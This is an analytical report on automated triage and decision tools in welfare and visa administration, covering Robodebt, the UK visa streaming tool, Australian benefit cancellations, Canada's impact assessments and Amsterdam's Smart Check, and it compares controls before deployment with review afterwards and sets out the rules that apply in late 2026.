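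Before the automated scheme, staff investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records and calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that the scheme raised as many in a week. It eventually raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

In 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review welfare decisions, found that debts of this kind could not be legally enforced. That should have ended the scheme, but a ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only the case of the person who had appealed. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level if it thought the rulings were wrong,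 but it did not. An appeal would have made the cases public.

An agency may have good reason not to follow a single ruling, since another tribunal member might disagree. But if the department believed its method was lawful, it had good reason to seek a higher ruling confirming it. It neither appealed nor changed the method, which let it keep raising debts on a basis the tribunal had rejected. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission she had never read one significant ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

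Only about one in 2,000 of the debts, roughly 400 cases, reached the tribunal, so there were also few rulings to notice. Nobody had labelled Robodebt cases in the records. Carney describes how staff identified them by searching debt files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings, a sign of averaging. They could not do this for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked the department to look again and gave up when it refused.

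A court case stopped the scheme. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Carney points out that the case succeeded only because the scheme broke the law, and asks what would stop a future system that was lawful but badly inaccurate.

About 381,000 people had paid approximately A$751 million towards invalid debts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to withdraw about A$1.76 billion of debts, including refunds of money already paid. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this payment as interest, and it comes to less than A$300 for each person eligible for a share.

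Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that new evidence from the Royal Commission led the court to set aside that settlement. In June 2026 the judge approved another, worth A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. People were still waiting for part of their compensation more than six years after the scheme ended.

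Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and the new tribunal's leaders can refer systemic problems to department heads and ministers. A department has three months to report what it has done about a referral. These changes address the weakness that Robodebt exposed, although Carney notes that nothing guarantees a substantive remedy. The tribunal can also see a pattern only if enough affected people appeal.

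### What carries over when software only sorts

The system that picked people out also made the adverse decision in most of the Michigan cases and nearly all the Australian ones. A triage tool leaves that decision to an official, so neither scheme's error rate indicates how often triage goes wrong.

The difficulty of correcting errors does carry over to triage. A triage tool can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and a successful appeal against one refusal may not change the rule that flagged the applicant. Past cases are harder to repair than in the two debt schemes. An authority can cancel a false debt and refund a known sum. If the software wrongly flagged a visa application, however, someone has to decide the application again, because removing the flag does not show whether the officer would have granted the visa without it.

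### The UK visa tool and its past refusals

The Home Office's traffic-light streaming tool gave visa applicants of certain nationalities a higher risk score. The Home Office admitted that it had a list of suspect nationalities but kept the list secret. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and the technology campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory.

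JCWI's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) also describes a feedback loop. Officers examined applicants from listed countries more sceptically and refused more of them, and those refusals helped keep the countries on the list. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries should be refused, but only one country is listed. If officers find all the weak applications from the listed country but only four in ten from the other, they refuse 10% of applicants from the first and 4% from the second. The listed country then looks two and a half times as risky, although the applicants are equally good.

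The Home Office told ITPro that the tool complied fully with equality law and was used "to allocate applications, not to decide them". To assess that defence, the court would have had to consider how much the colours influenced officers, the same question Bolt had raised at Croydon. The Home Office withdrew the tool in the first week of August 2020, before any judgment. It promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and said it would assess the new system's effects on equality and data protection.

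JCWI called this the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. The challenge stopped the tool, probably sooner than a full hearing would have. But no judge ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory, so people it had flagged had no judgment to rely on when disputing an old refusal.

The commitments JCWI listed covered only future applications, with no promise to reopen past refusals. In contrast, the Dutch government promised to reverse decisions made under its student-grant profile and compensate the students. There were probably many British cases, since Croydon alone refused about 3,300 red applications in the first two months of 2017 and the tool was in use for five years.

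The Home Office could reasonably object that an officer had decided each application and that many of the refusals were right. Reopening them all would also have taken officers away from new applicants. But the Home Office could have ordered blind second decisions on a random sample of refusals from the listed nationalities. If officers had granted many of these applications the second time, there would have been a strong case for offering to reconsider every refusal in that group. These checks would have required a record of each application's colour and the nationalities on the list at the time.

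A new decision would have come too late for some applicants. JCWI mentions four siblings from Nigeria who could not travel to the UK for their sister's wedding. A new decision might still have helped them with future applications, if officers would otherwise have counted the old refusal against them.

### Australia's automatic benefit cancellations

After Robodebt, Australian officials had good reason to check other automated systems carefully. One was the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory activities such as appointments. People who miss enough activities enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure could cost them four weeks of benefit. An employee of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the employee recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment.

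Until April 2022 the law required cancellation at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people up to July 2024.

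The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had drafted the change. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked about the wording but accepted the department's assurance that its processes would not need to change.

Quality checks did not catch the mistake either. Services Australia had a system for checking whether decisions complied with the law, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful. The Ombudsman therefore thought such a check probably would not have found the problem.

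Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The unlawful cancellations had averaged about eight a week, so the delay of almost ten months may have led to around 350 more.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations at the first warning, but thought it should have acted well before July, once it had the draft advice. There was a good case for pausing in September, because a temporary pause would not have hurt any job seeker, while each cancellation took a month's income from someone likely to be living below the poverty line.

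DEWR could identify the 964 people from records of each cancellation, but compensating them was harder. It decided that social security law offered no practical remedy and used a discretionary compensation scheme instead. It offered payment only where it thought a lawful decision would have left the benefit in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,450 each.

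DEWR's approach has some logic, because an official might lawfully have cancelled some of these payments, but nobody had considered the circumstances at the time. The Ombudsman found it unfair to expect people who disagreed with the outcome to gather evidence about events up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Because the government's mistake and delay partly caused the lack of evidence, it would have been fairer to give people the benefit of the doubt.

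The system's history also shows that a repair can cause new errors. In April 2020 DEWR's technical staff found a fault that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and in 2021 they found another with the same effect. DEWR released repairs for both in August and September 2023. Those repairs created a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before DEWR fixed it in April 2024. An authority therefore needs to check a sample of cases after a repair as well as before it.

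DEWR later paused other penalties, including cancellations for people who did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. These cancellations were much more common. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts them at more than 80,000 in one year, whether or not they were lawful.

The cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026, together with payment suspensions for refusing work. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the cancellations. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the head of the department, Duggan, had made their return conditional on successful system tests, better guidance for staff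 and further safeguards. The penalties that affected the original 964 people remain paused until the government puts human decision-making in place, which it expects to do in early 2027.

Compensation now extends to this larger group. DEWR is searching its data for the people most likely to qualify, and in October 2026 it began inviting them in batches to claim. This spares many of them from discovering the mistake themselves, but the search is also a form of triage. People it misses can still apply, but only if they find out that their cancellation may have been unlawful.

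## Controls before deployment compared with review afterwards

Australia's employment department made the return of automatic benefit cancellations conditional on successful system tests. Testing first helps because repairing software is easier than finding and compensating everyone it has harmed. But a test before launch can use only what the authority already knows, and some faults appear only once real cases arrive.

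### Five ways to check a system before launch

Authorities use five main controls before they rely on triage software:

- **Impact questionnaire:** officials answer set questions about the system and its possible effects, and the answers determine which safeguards it needs.
- **Peer review:** experts who did not build the system examine its method and documentation.
- **Test on past data:** developers run the software on old cases and compare its results with the known outcomes.
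- **Silent run:** the software scores incoming cases, but staff do not see the scores and decide as before.
- **Limited pilot:** staff use the scores on real cases for a short period or in one office.

Questionnaires and peer reviews are based on a description of the system, so they can reveal a missing appeal route or an unsound method, but not a fault that the documents leave out. A test on past data measures what the software does, although it suffers from selective labels, because past decisions affected which outcomes were recorded. A silent run also tests the system on current cases without showing staff the scores, so it harms nobody but cannot show whether staff would defer to them. Finding that out requires a pilot, which exposes real applicants to the system's mistakes.

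### Canada's assessment of its visa tool

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about reducing that risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the risk-reduction points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

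That deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II and requires fewer safeguards. Questions about data carry slightly more points (55) than questions about the effects on people (52). Under the instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

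The assessment placed the immigration department's tool for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II, which means moderate and reversible effects. Das and colleagues found that it rated the tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department reasoned that the tool only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. This reasoning is fair for refusals, which officers still decide, but weaker for applicants the software does not approve, because the sorting can affect how long they wait.

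Outsiders can check little of this. Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer, and the assessment repeatedly refers to bias tests and other records that the department has not published.

The National Research Council's peer review describes the model as a decision tree trained on past decisions, of which a fairly small share were refusals. Because a model can score well on accuracy while missing a rare class, the department used under-sampling, which leaves some approvals out of the training data to make the mix more even. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also recommended trying more complex methods, such as random forests and neural networks, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

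This advice about the model was useful, but the reviewers looked mainly at the modelling and not at how officers decide. So they were unlikely to learn whether officers treat a missing automatic approval as a warning sign, or whether the past decisions used for training were sound.

Das and colleagues then compared these documents with applicants' own accounts. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 groups by topic, and the researchers closely read the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, about 5% of the total. They describe three mismatches:

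- **Knowledge:** officials can inspect the decision tree, while applicants try to work out from strangers' experiences how much money in the bank is enough.
- **Place:** the documents describe one procedure for everyone, while applicants suspect that nationality, travel history and visa office affect the result. The assessment covers bias by gender but says little about nationality or wealth.
- **Time:** the assessment treats a refusal as reversible, while applicants plan births, weddings and jobs around an answer whose date they cannot predict.

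The posts are weak evidence about the software. People chose whether to post, few mentioned an algorithm, and nobody knew which tier an application had been in. A delay could have come from a staff shortage. The study is more persuasive about the questionnaire, because a system's effects can be rated as moderate and reversible without anyone asking people who have waited for a visa how the wait affected them.

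### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam prepared its welfare model with unusual care. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Both admissions appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which journalists obtained several versions of Amsterdam's model and had the city run their tests on its data.

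When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to an investigator, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find errors.

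The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. How unfair this looks depends on the measure:

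| Original model | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Flags that were wrong** | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications** | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch nationals do worse on the second row and better on the others. The city decided to equalise the third row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That row is the product of the two above it:

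**share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong**

If the model still flagged 53% of the non-Dutch group, only 25.8% of those flags could be wrong for the group's third-row figure to match the Dutch 13.7%. That would make the second-row figures less equal. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise all these measures at once.

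The city corrected the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count for more than others. It gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among sound applications. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for, grew.

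Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose applications better than staff did. The entry still included both claims in September 2025, although it also listed the model as out of use.

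The live pilot in 2023 contradicted them. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged.

The training data probably caused much of the excess flagging. Over half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications. In data split evenly between cases that deserve investigation and cases that don't, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have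 fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose that 160 of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but with numbers this small the true ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about another year of testing.

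In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told councillors that he would have found such a biased result hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot worked as intended, since the city found the faults before it relied on the model permanently. But the earlier test and correction had given the city false confidence. Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. It has postponed a promised report on their biases several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the choice "a bit like no decision".

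Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application in the pilot alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants any better.

### Proof before adoption, or evidence from use

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, wants governments to meet stricter conditions before they adopt an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He argues that such policies make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. He proposes instead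 that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed that justification and a democratic process had approved it.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes people on benefits, could advise the city but not veto its plans. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Elected councillors first heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start, and at least one of them felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval.

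Green's rule would have forced an open debate much earlier, but the best evidence about Smart Check came from using it. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, makes the general point that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". A silent run could provide some of the proof Green asks for without affecting anyone. An elected body could then vote separately on a pilot and on permanent use.

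In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, the American law professors Engstrom and Ho (2020) find weaknesses in both kinds of control under US law and recommend gathering the evidence throughout a system's life. Public consultation before launch covers a fixed version of a model, which may have changed by the time an agency uses it. Courts that review decisions later often lack the expertise. In Arkansas, a lawyer obtained a benefits algorithm as a 21-page printout that was very hard to scrutinise, and the court blocked the tool because the agency had not notified people of the change.

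Engstrom and Ho consider an oversight board that would examine systems both before and after launch, but they worry about its cost and whether it would know enough operational detail. They propose *prospective benchmarking*, in which an agency introducing a tool has staff decide a random group of cases without it, then compares the results. This comparison measures whether decisions are better or worse with the software than without it, which a control sample does not.

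In an invented example, officials get 8% of cases wrong on their own and 6% wrong with a tool. If a panel establishes the right answer in 1,000 cases from each group, the margin of error on the 2-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With 2,000 cases from each group, the margin falls to 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the improvement, but Amsterdam's whole pilot covered fewer than 1,600 cases.

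Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Staff who have worked with a tool may start to look only for what it flags, even when it is switched off, which would hide errors they now share with it. Staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard to outperform it. If the tool is good, people in the comparison group miss its benefits. This last objection is weak at the start, when nobody knows whether the tool is good, and becomes stronger as favourable results build up.

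### Why prevention falls short in large benefit systems

Carney, an Australian expert on social security law, agrees that the period before launch deserves the most investment in principle, since automated systems can do so much damage so quickly. But he doubts the usual measures work when a government wants a scheme badly enough. The same government proposes the system, controls the information about it and dominates the public debate, and it has often already counted the expected savings in its budget. He thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably be adequate protection, but governments have never seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay.

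He is also sceptical of *co-design*, in which future users help to shape a system, because officials tend to consult them only after deciding what to build. Smart Check fits this description fairly well. The Participation Council could change the list of variables, but the city had already decided to use an algorithm.

Carney also objects to rules that require more safeguards for systems classed as higher risk, as Canada's four levels do. His example is an Australian error in apportioning wages. When someone's working fortnight overlapped two benefit fortnights, the government's computers misapplied the law on how to divide the earnings. Each mistake was small, so a risk assessment might well have rated it as minor, yet at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments built up over the years. An error of A$5 a fortnight would add up to A$130 a year for one person and A$13 million a year for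 100,000 people.

He would replace risk levels with a regulator that looks for actual harm and can enforce its findings. This is a good way to address small errors on a large scale, but a regulator can measure harm only after it has begun. Deciding which of many planned systems to test first still requires some estimate of risk.

### Prior rules or later liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways a state can reduce harm. It can set safety rules in advance, or it can make those who cause harm pay afterwards, so that the threat of payment makes them careful. He identified four conditions that favour one or the other.

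Liability works better than regulation when the person creating a risk understands it better than a regulator does. This favours liability for a benefits office, which knows its own claims better than a central regulator does. But Amsterdam's experience suggests that before launch the office may not understand the risk either.

The threat of liability does little to deter someone who cannot afford the damages. Governments can pay, as Australia did after Robodebt. But taxpayers bear the cost, often after the responsible officials and ministers have left their posts, so the payment may do little to make later officials more careful.

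Controls before deployment work better than review afterwards when those who cause harm are unlikely to face a claim. This applies strongly to triage, because people seldom know that software flagged them. Even Robodebt's demands for money seldom led to a tribunal case.

Liability incurs administrative costs only when harm occurs, while prior rules impose them on safe and unsafe systems alike. This difference matters less than usual for triage because one assessment covers every case the system will handle. A €500,000 assessment of a system that handles a million cases costs 50 cents a case.

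Two of the four conditions, the chance of escaping suit and cost, therefore favour strong rules set in advance for public triage, and ability to pay partly does too. Shavell concluded that using both methods is often best. But his assumption that a regulator supervises private parties fits public bodies badly, because a department that fills in its own questionnaire is both the regulator and the party being supervised.

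### Which control catches which failure

The table compares the controls for seven kinds of failure. A *biased proxy* is a characteristic that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. *Drift* is a change in the cases over time that makes a model less accurate. The last row shows whether each control can prevent the harm, and the other rows show whether it can find the fault.

| Failure | Questionnaire or peer review | Test on past data | Silent run or pilot | Review afterwards |
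|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlawful rule** | Sometimes | No | Unlikely | Yes, but often late |
| **Biased proxy** | Unlikely | Often | Often, with enough cases | Yes, by comparing groups |
| **Error in live data** | Unlikely | No | Often | Yes, if records survive |
| **Drift** | No | Partly | Only while it lasts | Yes, with repeated samples |
| **Unusual individual facts** | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if the person can respond |
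| **Gaming** | Can anticipate it | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| **Irreversible harm** | Sometimes | Sometimes | Silent run: sometimes; pilot: at a risk | No, unless before effect |

A lawyer who reads the actual rules before launch can stop an unlawful rule from taking effect, and Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. But legal checks failed to stop Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations. Tests and pilots compare software with officials' decisions, so they miss a mistake of law that both share. Courts have caught such mistakes later. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law did not strike a fair balance with the right to privacy. An Australian court stopped the Robodebt scheme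 only after more than four years.

Officials are poor at spotting a biased proxy in a list of variables, as they were with the Dutch student grant. Amsterdam's first test on earlier applications found a bias, but the correction did not last. Its pilot found another bias but may have had too few cases to be sure. Comparisons of whole groups after launch revealed the disparities in Dutch grant checks and American tax audits. Such studies remain rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service using five years of real decisions, notes that there is little evidence on how deployed public systems behave.

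Data errors often arise only in the live system. A silent run could have revealed the faulty queries at the Allegheny child welfare hotline if someone had compared its inputs with the families' records, but a test on clean historical data would not have. Researchers were later able to recalculate the scores because the correct data still existed. Records can also be out of date. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of a person who once had too much wealth for benefits but no longer does. An algorithm will still treat that person as ineligible unless the municipality has recorded the change.

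Peer reviewers cannot detect future drift from documents, but they can recommend frequent retraining, as the Canadian reviewers did. Testing a model on cases more recent than its training data gives some warning, but Amsterdam tested on applications from 2021 and 2022 and still got different results in 2023. A pilot detects changes only until it ends, so an authority needs to check random samples of cases at regular intervals afterwards.

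No test that uses recorded data can detect individual circumstances that nobody recorded. These might come up in a pilot if staff speak to applicants, but a short pilot will include few unusual cases. Internal reviews of British disability awards, for example, changed more decisions once staff began contacting claimants.

Canada's questionnaire covers the risk that people will exploit a system, so officials can at least prepare for gaming. Testing before deployment is unlikely to reveal much of it, because past data come from before anyone knew about the tool and few people will learn to exploit it during a short trial. Das and colleagues describe visa applicants who share theories online about what officials want to see, and warn that this may encourage some to misrepresent their circumstances. Random checks of cases the tool passed can catch some misrepresentation, but not a forgery good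 enough to deceive the reviewer too. Engstrom and Ho warn that an agency may never detect some evasion.

Irreversible harm is the best argument for prior controls. A questionnaire that asks whether a decision can be undone, as Canada's does, may lead a department to require a human check if officials answer realistically. Testing the system on past cases, or running it on new ones without using its scores, can show how often people with low scores later came to harm. Figures from Spain's domestic violence system show the same thing. A pilot uses the scores in real decisions, so it exposes some people to the risk, though fewer than full deployment would. Review afterwards can prevent irreversible harm only if it happens before the decision takes effect.

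### What the law requires in late 2026

Canada, the European Union and the US federal government all combine duties before launch with duties afterwards.

| Rules | Before use | After launch | Is triage covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | Impact assessment; legal advice; peer review from Level II | Monitoring; updated assessment; a way to challenge decisions | Yes, if the tool supports a decision |
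| **EU: AI Act, high-risk duties** (from 2 December 2027) | Risk and data checks; technical documents; rights assessment by public bodies | Logs; human oversight; monitoring; incident reports | Mostly, for benefits and visas |
| **US: federal memorandum M-25-21** | Testing; impact assessment | Monitoring; trained human oversight; appeals | Only if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action |

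Canada's directive took effect in 2019, and the government last amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Since 2023, they have had to publish the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch, according to the government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They must then monitor outcomes and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

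According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that supports a decision "at any point in the decision-making process", even if an officer makes the final one. This clearly includes the visa tool. The immigration department's exemption for tools that only assign files is defensible only if the assignment does not affect the result. The directive is a government policy, not an act of Parliament, so the government that wants the systems also enforces it.

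The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when public bodies use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine visa and asylum applications. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by the start date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they change the design significantly before then. Until the duties apply, benefits offices in the EU must still follow data protection and equality law.

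The Act exempts some AI that performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and giving each applicant a risk score normally counts as profiling. A model like Smart Check would therefore probably be covered. The Dutch student-grant rule might not be, because people wrote its point system and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Its effect on students would have been the same either way. Tools that select tax returns for audit are also largely outside the high-risk list.

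The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave US agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before use. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

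Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. A system can meet this definition even if a human makes the decision. But an agency can argue that a score which only puts a file in a slower queue is not a principal basis for any such decision or action. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so a state unemployment office like Michigan's or a county hotline like Allegheny's would have the same duties only if state or local rules imposed them.
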